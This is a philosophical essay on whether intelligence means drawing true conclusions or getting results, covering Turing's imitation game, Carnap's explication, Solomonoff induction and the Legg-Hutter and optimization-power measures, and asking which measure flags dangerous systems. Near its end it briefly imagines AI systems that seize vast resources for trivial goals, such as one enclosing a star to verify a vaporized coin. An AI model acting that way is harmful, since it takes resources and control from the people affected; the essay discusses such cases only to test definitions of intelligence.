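# Intelligence as True Inference or as Practical Effectiveness, and When an Agent Counts as a Threat

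## Why the definition of intelligence depends on what it is for

Intelligence has no agreed definition. Psychologists use the word for whatever lets some people learn and reason better than others, dictionary definitions tend to emphasize understanding, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) tend to emphasize success at tasks. Two meanings matter most in arguments about AI. An intelligent system can mean one that is good at working out what is true or one that is good at getting results. These abilities mostly go together in people, so everyday speech rarely has to separate them. A machine can have one without the other, and then the choice of meaning affects the answers to two different questions: which systems have minds, and which are dangerous.

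A hypothetical forecasting system takes in weather readings, economic statistics and news, and prints forecasts, such as rain in Lisbon tomorrow or a change of government by June. Its forecasts are nearly always right, and it does nothing except print them. A second hypothetical program, a few hundred lines long, copies itself from one computer to the next through a single flaw in a common operating system and erases every disk it reaches. It contains no information about hospitals or banks, and it would stop spreading if someone repaired the flaw.

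Most people would probably call the forecaster more intelligent and the spreading program more worrying, so a ranking by intelligence, in the sense that favours the forecaster, is not a ranking by danger. Intelligence can still add to danger. A spreading program that could find new flaws by itself would be much worse, and a person with money or an army could do a great deal with the forecasts.

A system's environment is everything outside it that it can register or affect. A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour tends towards even when something gets in the way. An agent is a system whose behaviour can be explained by such goals and would change if its actions had different effects. A belief is a state inside a system that represents how things are, and so can be true or false. Inference is forming a belief from evidence. The forecaster infers a great deal but has no visible goal,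 while the spreading program changes its environment drastically with almost no inference.

Under the inference definition, intelligence is the ability to reach true or well-calibrated conclusions from many kinds of evidence. (A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time.) Under the effectiveness definition, intelligence is the ability to bring about chosen outcomes across many environments. The forecaster is highly intelligent under the inference definition but hardly intelligent under the effectiveness definition, because it doesn't bring anything about. The spreading program is more worrying, but it is not very intelligent under either definition, because it gets only one result in one kind of environment. Spotting dangers therefore requires more than a good definition of intelligence.

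### Turing's replacement question

The mathematician Alan Turing had the same trouble with the word "think". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) declined to settle "Can machines think?" by looking at how people ordinarily use the words, since that would make it a matter for an opinion poll. He thought the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with one about an imitation game. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He expected that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes.

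Turing's imitation game comes close to an operational definition, one that defines a term by a procedure for measuring it. The best-known example is from the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, points out that this definition excludes dogs, infants and people who cannot read. Researchers have also built programs specifically to solve IQ problems, so a high score need not indicate ability at anything else. Boring knew that his definition was narrow and accepted that for the sake of rigour. Turing claimed less for his game. He allowed that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. Such a machine could fail the game, so failure is only weak evidence that a machine cannot think.

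The game also suits one purpose much better than another. Turing liked the way it separates intellectual from physical capacities, and under its rules the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations". For someone who wants to know whether there is a mind at the other end of the wire, that is a merit. For someone who wants to know what the machine could do to a power grid, the rule shuts out the most useful evidence. (Not all of it: a machine that wins has misled a person through text alone, which is a practical skill.)

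### Explication and its four criteria

Turing replaced a vague question with a clearer one. Rudolf Carnap, a German-American philosopher of science, described a general method for doing the same with concepts, which he called explication. It replaces an inexact concept, the explicandum, with an exact one, the explicatum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, the first step is to clarify informally which use of the word is meant. The logician Alfred Tarski, for instance, gave an exact account of "true" as it occurs in "true sentence", but not as it occurs in "true friend". The replacement comes after this clarification, and Carnap judged it by four criteria.

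The first criterion is similarity. The new concept must be usable in most of the cases where people used the old one, but it can differ considerably. For example, the zoologist's concept of a fish excludes whales, which the everyday concept once included, and is more useful to biology as a result. Chen gives an example of a definition that fails this test, intelligence as one's time over 100 metres. The second criterion, exactness, requires explicit rules of use that connect the concept to others in science. Chen says the Cambridge Dictionary's definition falls short here because it explains intelligence in terms of understanding and learning well, which are not precisely defined either. The third is fruitfulness. A fruitful concept figures in many general laws, as temperature does and "warm" does not. An exact concept may still not be fruitful. Carnap knew of psychological measures based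 on precisely described tests that psychologists discarded because they never found the laws they had hoped for. The last criterion, simplicity, decides between candidates that meet the others about equally well.

These criteria conflict with one another. The International Astronomical Union's 2006 definition of "planet" provided a clear rule but excluded Pluto, a case that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* treats as largely unproblematic. Intelligence is harder to define. Defining it as the speed at which someone solves a thousand equations would be simple and exact, but far from what anyone means by the word. No formula determines how much similarity to the everyday concept to give up for how much fruitfulness. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, emphasizes the role that the new concept has to play in a theory, and concludes that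 several replacements can be adequate and none uniquely correct. The everyday concept of a fish, for example, works perfectly well for a fishmonger and is inadequate only in biology.

### Carnap's two probabilities

Carnap developed the method in a book about probability, a subject on which rival schools had spent years attacking one another's definitions. He found that the schools were trying to define two different things. One is the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, as in "given the fossils, birds probably descend from dinosaurs". The other is long-run relative frequency, as in "the probability of a six with this die is one in six". Degree of support applies to statements, while relative frequency applies to properties and kinds of event and can be established only by observation. Carnap called them probability₁ and probability₂, held that no broader concept covers both,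 and thought the quarrel futile because science needs both.

A smaller split of the same sort shows what goes wrong without one. Scientists say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis. Write P(H) for the probability of hypothesis H before the evidence E comes in, and P(H | E) for its probability given the evidence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Carnap came to distinguish two meanings:

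- absolute confirmation: P(H | E) is greater than some fixed threshold, say 0.9;
- incremental confirmation: P(H | E) is greater than P(H).

Suppose a medical test raises the probability of a rare disease from 1% to 15%. The result confirms the disease incrementally but not absolutely, because the disease is still unlikely. Evidence that lowers the probability of a hypothesis from 99% to 95% disconfirms it incrementally but leaves it confirmed absolutely. In 1945, the philosopher Carl Hempel showed that a few plausible principles about confirmation imply the absurd conclusion that every statement confirms every other. Carnap argued that some of these principles concern absolute confirmation and others incremental confirmation. The argument seemed to work only because it used the same word for both. An argument about AI could fail in the same way if one step were true of systems that are good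 at finding things out and the next were true only of systems that are good at achieving their goals.

### One word, two jobs

Someone who asks whether a machine has a mind wants to know whether it has what people have when they understand something. For this purpose, it matters a lot that a definition of intelligence stays close to ordinary use, and it has to connect with belief, evidence and reasons. The inference definition seems more natural here, though it is not a definition of mind, because a weather model also draws good conclusions from evidence.

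Someone trying to identify dangerous systems needs a definition of intelligence that supports true generalisations about how systems affect their surroundings, and can accept one that is far from ordinary use. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that machines smarter than humans would be likely to destroy humanity, choose their definition for this purpose. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses "intelligence" to mean capabilities at predicting and steering the world, whatever inner process produces them. Prediction here means assigning probabilities to what will happen, and steering means choosing actions that move the world towards a particular outcome. They reason that an AI system that did world-class science thousands of times faster than the best scientists would have enormous effects even if it were, by some stricter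 standard, "not truly intelligent". This seems right as far as it goes, but the definition puts prediction and steering under one label, so a reader still has to check which of the two a given step of the argument depends on.

The Oxford philosopher Peter Strawson objected to the whole method of replacing puzzling everyday concepts with tidy scientific ones. He wrote that to do so is "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many philosophical problems come from the ambiguities of ordinary language and disappear once the language is clearer. Strawson's objection is still fairly strong for questions about minds, because a person who wonders whether a chatbot understands her will not be satisfied with a table of its success rates. It is much weaker for questions about danger, because those were already about effects.

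Chen opposes splitting the definition for a different reason. If "more intelligent" meant one thing when comparing two people and another when comparing two machines, misunderstandings would multiply and nobody could compare humans with AI. Chen therefore proposes a single universal definition that combines the ability to predict accurately with the ability to benefit from the predictions. But the inference and effectiveness definitions each apply to both people and machines, so we can still compare the two if we make clear which definition we mean. Combining the definitions also creates a problem, because a superb forecaster that never acts could get the same total score as a mediocre system with a little of each ability.

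One definition may still prevail. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) discusses two precedents from the theory of computation. Turing's exact account of what a step-by-step procedure can compute is a compelling model of explication. "Feasible" computation, roughly what a machine can compute in practice, has been harder to define because each attempt to make it exact sharpens one use of the word at the expense of others. Intelligence looks more like feasibility in this respect. The comparison with probability is also imperfect, because Carnap's two probabilities belong to different sorts of thing, whereas inference and effectiveness are abilities of the same systems, and each may depend on the other. If no system could have much of one without the other, the two definitions would pick out the same systems, and the distinction would make little practical difference.

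### About seventy definitions

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists eighteen definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, thirty-five from psychologists and eighteen from AI researchers. Some emphasize true inference, such as the Random House dictionary's "aptitude in grasping truths", while others emphasize practical effectiveness, such as AI researcher Ben Goertzel's "achieving complex goals in complex environments". Many combine the two, including psychologist David Wechsler's, which covers purposeful action, rational thought and effective dealings with the environment.

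Ten of the eighteen definitions from AI researchers mention goals or ends, compared with none of the eighteen from dictionaries, encyclopedias and expert groups. People who build machines to do things apparently define intelligence by what gets done, as one would expect if the definition depends on its purpose. But the proportions are weak evidence, because the AI researchers who collected the definitions had their own to offer, the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

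Legg and Hutter see more agreement in the list than this suggests. They read many of the entries as making the same point in different words. They also consider the ability to learn or understand already implicit in the ability to achieve goals, because it is part of what lets an agent succeed so widely. This is a substantial claim about what makes agents succeed, and a definition cannot make it true. Wang (2019) stresses in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* that the choice of definition influences the path research takes. In another version of the paper, Wang calls the existing working definitions not equivalent and even incompatible.

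*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that prediction alone satisfies none of five established definitions of intelligence, since achieving goals, learning from experience and planning also require motivation and a grasp of cause and effect. By that standard the forecaster in the opening case is not intelligent, though it has a fair claim to be under the Random House wording.

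### Nine test systems

Almost any definition of intelligence counts a physicist as intelligent and a brick as unintelligent. Definitions give different answers in stranger cases, such as the nine systems below. The weather model and the virus are real counterparts of the forecaster and the spreading program.

| System | What it does | Why it is a useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Weather model | Turns atmospheric measurements into forecasts | It can be accurate and takes no action |
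| Thermostat | Switches heating on and off to hold a set temperature | It gets a result reliably from a single reading |
| Chess engine | Searches for winning moves | It outplays every human, at one game |
| Giant lookup table | Holds a ready-made reply to every possible input | Philosophers use it to ask whether the right behaviour is enough for a mind |
| Virus | Copies itself by means of the cells or computers it enters | It can do great harm with no sign of understanding |
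| Natural selection | Spreads inherited traits that help organisms reproduce | It yields intricate designs without foresight |
| Market | Combines many people's trades into prices | Prices can reflect information that no single trader has |
| Corporation | Coordinates staff and money under common rules | It seems to have aims, and its members have minds of their own |
| AI system that uses tools | Produces text, runs code, searches the web, sends messages | It has broad knowledge and some means to act on it |

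The virus is a good test of whether a definition of intelligence is too broad. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) discusses the proposal that intelligence means cognitive strategies that enable successful adaptation to an environment, with each system judged in its own setting. Every species that has survived evolution would then count as intelligent, and the word would no longer distinguish anything. The effectiveness definition avoids this problem only because it requires a system to achieve chosen outcomes in many environments, so how well it avoids the problem depends largely on how precisely its defenders can state those two conditions.

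## Intelligence as drawing true conclusions from varied evidence

The inference definition requires true or well-calibrated conclusions from many kinds of evidence and sets no conditions on goals or actions. It excludes the virus more easily because a virus reaches no conclusions.

The word "true" makes accuracy the standard, even when a false belief is useful or comforting. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they were probably sour. He feels better but has learned nothing about the grapes, so under the inference definition the belief counts against his intelligence.

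"Many kinds of evidence" adds breadth of both subject and data. A doctor who works from blood tests, X-rays and a patient's own account uses three kinds of data on one subject. If she can also work out from photographs and repair records why a bridge cracked, she has transferred her ability to a second subject. A bundle of a thousand narrow programs might cover as many subjects as she does, but it would fail on any problem that none of the programs was built for.

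### How to score a forecast

Most conclusions worth reaching are uncertain, so a test of accuracy has to grade probabilities. Calibration alone is not enough, because it is too easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet. A second forecaster who says 80% on half the mornings and 20% on the others, and is right about those chances, is just as well calibrated but much more informative.

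The logarithmic score separates the two forecasters. Each earns the logarithm, to base 2, of the probability they gave to what then happened. The unit is the bit, the best possible score is zero, and every other score is negative. If the real chance of rain is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected score is

p × log₂ q + (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − q).

With an 80% chance of rain, different reports do as follows.

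| Reported chance of rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 80% | −0.32 | −2.32 | −0.72 |
| 90% | −0.15 | −3.32 | −0.79 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 | −1.34 |
| 100% | 0 | minus infinity | minus infinity |

The honest report scores best on average. Raising q slightly improves the score on wet days in proportion to p/q and worsens it on dry days in proportion to (1 − p)/(1 − q), and these effects balance only when q equals p. Someone who reports 100% gets the best score on the four days in five when it rains, but an infinite loss on the dry day.

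Some scoring rules encourage forecasters to exaggerate their confidence. If Anyone Builds It's *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* considers a rule that scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the right answer. If the chance of rain is 80%, reporting 100% scores 0.8 on average, while honestly reporting 80% scores only 0.68. (If Anyone Builds It gives 0.64, which leaves out the score from dry days.)

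Some other scoring rules also reward honesty, but only the logarithmic score gives the same total however one divides the questions. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain and a 50% chance of wind if it rains. On a wet and windy day, she scores −0.32 and −1. Her forecasts imply a 40% chance of rain and wind together, which scores −1.32 as a single question, the same total. AI developers also use this score to train systems to predict.

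The score also explains why good predictors come to agree. Two forecasters who are both within 0.01 bits of the best expected score in the rain example must both have reported between about 75% and 84%, and their forecasts converge as their scores approach the best one. This holds only if they have the same evidence, and only for what someone eventually observes. Two historians could predict every future archive discovery equally well and still disagree about what Caesar was thinking on a morning that left no trace, and scoring their predictions would never resolve that disagreement. So prediction is the easiest part of true inference to measure, and some of the rest may be impossible to measure.

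### Solomonoff induction

The score grades a predictor but gives no recipe for becoming a good one. Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, published a recipe for an ideal predictor in 1964. It treats the evidence as a string of binary digits and every computable way of assigning probabilities to the next digit as a hypothesis. All of these hypotheses are in play from the start. Each hypothesis H begins with a weight of 2^−K(H), where K(H) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Every extra bit of length therefore halves the weight. When evidence E arrives, the method multiplies each weight by the probability that H gave to E:

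new weight of H ∝ 2^−K(H) × P(E | H).

The forecast for the next digit is the average of all the hypotheses' forecasts, taken according to these weights.

Suppose the digits so far are 01010101. One program, 10 bits long, repeats "01" forever. Another, 15 bits long, prints "01" four times and then only ones. Both fit the evidence, but the shorter program has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight. If these were the only two hypotheses, the forecast probability of a 0 next would be 97%. If a 0 appears, the longer program is ruled out.

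The preference for short programs is a version of Ockham's razor, and it is an assumption. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Legg and Hutter as saying that preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data is "generally considered the rational and intelligent thing to do". A mathematical bound also supports the method. For any computable H, the weighted average gives any string of digits at least 2^−K(H) times the probability that H gives it. In logarithms, this means the method's total score never falls more than K(H) bits behind that of H. If a 1,000-bit program describes the world perfectly, someone using Solomonoff induction without knowing that program scores at most 1,000 bits worse than someone who knows it, even over a million digits.

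Nobody can carry the method out, because some programs run forever without producing their next digit, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of them. A computer could approach the right forecast by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but it could never determine how close it had come. The same problem affects measures built on Solomonoff's work. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg, 2011) calls the formal measure that Legg and Hutter developed "only asymptotically computable", which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. Program length also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes the lengths by no more than a fixed amount, but when there is little evidence, that amount can determine which hypothesis ranks highest.

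### Gamez's measure of predictive intelligence

David Gamez (2025), in *P*, proposes a measure of intelligence meant for practical use, and assumes that prediction is the most important component of intelligence. The measure adds up the accuracy of an agent's predictions in its usual surroundings, and adjusts for the complexity of the predictions and of those surroundings as the agent perceives them. Gamez tried it on an agent in a virtual maze and on an agent that predicted time-series data. He aims to place humans, animals and AI systems on one ratio scale, which has a true zero, so that it would be meaningful to call one agent twice as intelligent as another.

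Gamez (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, gave the mathematics of an earlier version, which compares the probabilities an agent assigns with the actual probabilities using the Hellinger distance. This distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a complete mismatch, and the score is 1 minus the distance. In the rain example, a report of 80% matches the actual probability and scores 1, a report of 50% scores about 0.77, and a report of 100% scores about 0.68. This measure penalizes overconfidence less severely than the logarithmic score does, but it requires the examiner to know the actual probabilities and not just the outcomes. In the maze, Gamez could find these probabilities by switching off the agent's learning and having it try every movement in every square.

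The predictions concern the agent's own future internal states, such as sensor readings, to be fair to agents with different senses. A small robot with distance sensors, a dog and a person may share a room, but it would be unfair to mark the person down for failing to predict smells that only the dog can detect.

This version also gives "many kinds of evidence" an exact meaning. When an agent performs well in two environments, the formula adds the scores and multiplies the sum by a factor, which is the complexity of the two environments described together divided by the sum of their separate complexities. This factor is close to one half when the environments are almost identical, so the second score adds almost nothing, and close to one when they are very different, so both scores count almost in full.

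The measure does not take goals into account. Gamez defends this with the example of two agents who want to move a heavy rock 50 metres. Both work out how to do it, but only one is strong enough. Under a measure based on goals, the stronger agent would count as more intelligent, even though the two differ only in strength. He adds that people achieve many rewarding goals, such as drinking beer and watching Netflix, that have very little to do with intelligence.

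### Which truths count

An accuracy score depends on which questions someone chooses to ask. A test battery for humans and pigeons could include arithmetic and spatial reasoning. Adding navigation, at which pigeons excel, would raise the pigeons' score. Gamez accepts that an agent's score is always relative to the environments tried so far and may change with the next one, since no one could test it in every possible environment. That is reasonable for a measuring instrument, but it weakens the claim to a single scale, because two examiners who choose different environments can rank the same two systems in opposite orders without either making a mistake.

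Trivial truths cause more trouble, because a system could create a huge number of internal counters, add 1 to each at every step, and predict them all perfectly. The adjustment for complexity gives each prediction almost no value, but Gamez concedes that the total could still be large, because predictions about the counters would count in every environment. He suggests weighting predictions by how strongly the internal states are statistically connected to the outside world.

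This would deal with the counters, but not with every pointless truth. A system that had memorized a million random digits from a printed table could predict each digit in it. Its predictions would be about the outside world, and they would be complex, since random digits barely compress, but they would be useless for understanding anything else. A truth can therefore be complex and about the world without being important. Perhaps the best repair within the inference definition is to require breadth, because what carries over to new kinds of evidence is seldom trivial.

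### Chen's umbrella

Chen thinks defining intelligence as predictive ability has a more basic problem than the choice of questions. Two people correctly predict rain, but only one takes an umbrella. Under that definition they are equally intelligent, even though one of them gets wet. Likewise, a student walking to school may correctly predict that she will be late, but the prediction alone doesn't explain why she starts to run.

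Chen's solution is to require benefit as well as accurate prediction, which Chen calls the Extended Predictive Hypothesis in a January 2026 preprint. The benefit has to come from acting on the prediction, so benefiting by luck doesn't count. Prediction can be "spontaneous", when someone thinks through possible actions without waiting for a stimulus, or "reactive", as when someone dodges a truck. Chen calls the ability to benefit "gainability" and divides it into thinking of possible actions and judging the value of their outcomes. In one example, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One cuts back on olive oil until the price falls. The other reserves olive presses cheaply in advance and makes a fortune renting them out at harvest time.

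The umbrella example is weaker than it looks, because the person without one may not mind getting wet, in which case leaving it at home was no mistake. Chen allows for this by letting each subject's own values determine what counts as a benefit, but then an examiner has to find out what the subject wants before giving a mark. An examiner can mark accuracy without knowing this. In the terms of If Anyone Builds It, steering has a free parameter, the destination, that prediction lacks. The heavy rock is also a problem for the amendment, because the strong agent benefits from its plan and the weak one does not.

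Gainability does include the ability to come up with promising actions, which accuracy leaves out because a forecaster can only answer the questions it considers. Two players could be equally good at predicting what will follow from any suggested move, while one of them thinks of more moves. Chen compares students who find ten solutions to a mathematical problem with students who find one or two.

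Does a predictor that never acts lack intelligence altogether? Chen argues that prediction without benefit would give an organism no survival advantage, and that others can recognize intelligence only through behaviour and its consequences. The survival argument explains why animals evolved to predict. *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction* (2025) also connects prediction in living things with control in uncertain environments, and stresses the part that bodies play. But how an ability arose doesn't settle what the ability is, and an engineer can build a predictor that never had to survive. As for recognition, anyone can score printed forecasts. So a predictor that never acts can be highly intelligent under the inference definition, though someone else may have had to do the acting that its knowledge required. (Good prediction often takes steering, as If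 Anyone Builds It points out, because someone has to plan the experiments.)

Chen also concludes that the AI systems now in wide commercial use are not truly intelligent, because they lack spontaneous prediction or gainability. This fits a program that labels photographs but is much less convincing for one that writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries a different approach.

### The weather model, the market and the virus

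Chen objects that the purely predictive definition would make weather forecasting systems intelligent, which most people would deny they are. But a weather model is both inactive and narrow, and the example doesn't show which of these traits makes people deny it. The forecaster in the opening case, which is just as inactive but predicts elections as well as rain, seems considerably more intelligent. This suggests that narrowness is much of the reason. The inference definition already counts narrowness against a system, so the weather model would score high on accuracy but low on breadth.

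Markets combine varied evidence, such as company accounts, crop reports and rumours, into a single kind of output, prices. *If Anyone Builds It* describes the stock market as predicting short-term share prices far better than any individual could across so many companies, because anyone who spots an error can get rich by correcting it. An individual can still do better on a single company, as Warren Buffett did when he made twelve billion dollars in six years on Bank of America. Under the inference definition, the market therefore has some intelligence, even though no trader holds most of the beliefs that its prices reflect. Those beliefs are hard to identify, because a share price isn't a probability and someone has to decide what it forecasts. Gamez has the same problem with brains and computers, where an observer must choose which physical states to treat as predictions.

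The virus scores close to zero because it never changes a prediction in response to evidence it has met. The shape of its proteins could be said to "predict" a certain kind of cell, but natural selection adjusts that shape over many generations. The result is the same under the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, because a virus benefits from copying itself without benefiting from any prediction. Both accounts match ordinary usage here, but the score doesn't show how dangerous something is. Gamez suggested in 2021 that predictive scores could help identify threatening AI systems, and reasoned that the machine learning systems of the time posed no threat to humanity because they scored very low on human psychology, the physical world and computer hacking. But a virus also scores close to zero on all three, and some viruses have killed millions of people.

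## Intelligence as getting results in the world

Under the effectiveness definition, a system's intelligence depends on the results it achieves, regardless of how it works internally. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), Legg and Hutter write, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, similarly writes in *Human Compatible* (2019) that machines are intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. *If Anyone Builds It* has the broadest definition, calling an intelligence "anything that does the work of intelligence", where that work is prediction and steering.

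The broadest wording sounds circular, and *If Anyone Builds It* defends it by comparing intelligences with engines. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have very little in common inside, but each converts another kind of energy into motion, so the word "engine" is still useful. Engineers can also measure how much motion an engine produces, but measuring intelligence in the same way requires deciding who chooses the outcomes and how many environments are enough.

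### Legg and Hutter's measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) turned their definition into a formula. In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Dog trainers use the same arrangement when they teach a trick with treats because they can't explain it in words.

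In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is one head, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds and one head in only 32%, so a good agent notices the bias and changes its guess to two.

The measure adds up an agent's success over every environment of this kind:

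Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

- π is the agent, a rule that turns everything that has happened so far into the next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
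- 2^−K(μ) is the environment's weight, where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity.
- Υ, a capital upsilon, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

Legg and Hutter limit total reward, so they don't have to decide how patient an agent should be. Researchers often shrink future rewards by a fixed percentage per step, but at 5% a step, a reward 100 steps away counts for less than 1% of its original value, which favours impatient agents.

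Legg and Hutter take the weights Solomonoff used for prediction and apply them to environments that respond to the agent's actions. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to guess what kind of environment it is in, and Legg and Hutter want to reward agents that try simple explanations first.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter note that if someone changed the rules, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers intervened. A simple program that records which action brought the most reward after each observation scores higher than Deep Blue, since it learns a little in almost every environment. Agents that plan ahead score higher still. In one environment, the agent must climb a playground slide for no reward before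 it can collect a large reward on the way down, and an agent that considers only the next step stays at the bottom. A virus scores almost nothing, because hardly any of these environments contain cells to infect.

The formula includes every environment, so nobody has to decide how many are enough. The examiner chooses which outcomes count, because the rewards are part of the environment. As a result, a capable system with fixed aims of its own can score low. For example, a very capable machine built to fill the world with tulips would score low if it ignored every reward for anything else, even though it would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted to use the land for other crops.

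The forecaster from the opening case can do well in environments that reward correct predictions, where printing a forecast is the only action an agent needs to take. Legg and Hutter still consider tests of pure prediction too limited, because success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

### Three environments and a change of language

Nobody can calculate Υ, because nobody can calculate K in general. A toy version with three environments can show how the weights work.

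| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| C | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The specialist's total is 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525, and the generalist's is 0.25 + 0.175 + 0.0875 = 0.5125. The specialist wins narrowly, despite doing much worse in two of the three environments, because A is the simplest environment and so has the most weight.

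But complexity is a program length, so, as in Solomonoff's method, it depends on the reference machine, the idealized computer that runs the program. Suppose B has complexity 1 and A has complexity 2 on another reference machine. The specialist's total then falls to 0.35 and the generalist's rises to 0.5625, which reverses their ranking even though both agents behave exactly as before.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged this problem. The length of a program that translates between two machines limits how much any weight can change, but even a 10-bit translator allows a change by a factor of 1,024. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machines were simple.

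Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be without that condition. Their example is AIXI, an ideal, uncomputable agent that Hutter had devised earlier. AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its weights, so it gets the highest possible Υ if the examiner uses the same reference machine. But one can construct an environment that gives zero reward forever if the agent starts with the action AIXI would choose, and full reward forever if it starts with any other. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. On that machine AIXI, still using its original weights, scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any computable behavior, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which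 it scores almost as high as anything can.

Solomonoff's predictor recovers from a bad choice of language because it keeps receiving evidence whatever it predicts, but an agent that takes actions learns only the consequences of those actions. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic" weighting of possible environments that gives most of the weight to one that looks normal while the agent follows a prescribed routine and punishes it forever after the first departure. An agent that keeps to the routine sees exactly what it would see if there were no punishment, so it never gets evidence against the threat. It will depart only if it expects almost no reward from staying. Similarly, a villager who believes that the gods kill anyone who leaves the valley gets no evidence against that belief by staying.

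One could object that these reference machines are rigged, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the ranking he was looking for does not exist. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

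That objection seems right about the claim to a single objective scale, but it is less damaging for someone with a particular purpose. A hospital choosing between two systems can weight environments by how often it expects to meet them and ignore program length. It would get a useful ranking, though a shipping company doing the same might get the opposite one.

### Optimization power

Yudkowsky's measure uses the system's own preferences instead of an examiner's rewards. As he explains in *Measuring Optimization Power*, it needs a ranking of outcomes from the system's point of view and some way of measuring how large a set of outcomes is. One counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, divides by the number of all possible outcomes, and turns the fraction into bits:

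optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes).

An outcome in the best 1/1,024 of possible outcomes scores 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the 10th power. Suppose a safe has ten on-off switches and opens at only one of the 1,024 settings. A burglar who opens it scores 10 bits. If half of the settings opened it, the burglar would score 1 bit.

As with Chen's measure, an observer can't give a score without knowing what the system prefers. (How to work out what a machine prefers is a separate problem, about when a system counts as an agent at all.)

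The observer also has to decide what would have happened anyway. A wet lawn may be rare among the possible states of a garden, but a gardener who waters it during a storm has achieved nothing. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several proposed measures, therefore assumes a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. The gardener scores close to zero against this default because the storm would have wet the lawn anyway.

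Bits measure how small a target is, but a smaller target can be easier to hit. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two tasks that each require a string of ten million binary digits. In the first, the digits must alternate. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings do, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form a pleasant song when played as an audio file. Many more strings qualify, so success is worth fewer bits, yet this task is much harder than the first, which a few lines of code can solve. Yudkowsky answered that the person who thinks of those few lines has already done the searching, and that a system limited to blind guessing would find alternating digits harder. This is a fair defence of the measure, but it means that equal scores can reflect very different abilities in systems that start with different knowledge.

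The number of bits can also be tiny when the consequences are enormous. Another reader imagined an AI system whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss. The system vaporizes the coin, then encloses a star to power an endless search for evidence that the coin survived. It still scores only about one bit, since half of all tosses would have met the goal anyway. An observer who treated the enclosed star as a goal would get a far higher figure. So to notice the danger, an observer has to measure what a system does to pursue its final goal, as well as the goal itself.

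### The ten-billion-dollar gift

Suppose Bill Gates gave someone ten billion dollars. She could suddenly achieve far more goals in far more environments, but few people would say that she had become more intelligent. Luke Muehlhauser uses this example in Intelligence Explosion's *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*. His remedy is to divide optimization power by the resources used to get it:

intelligence = optimization power ÷ resources used.

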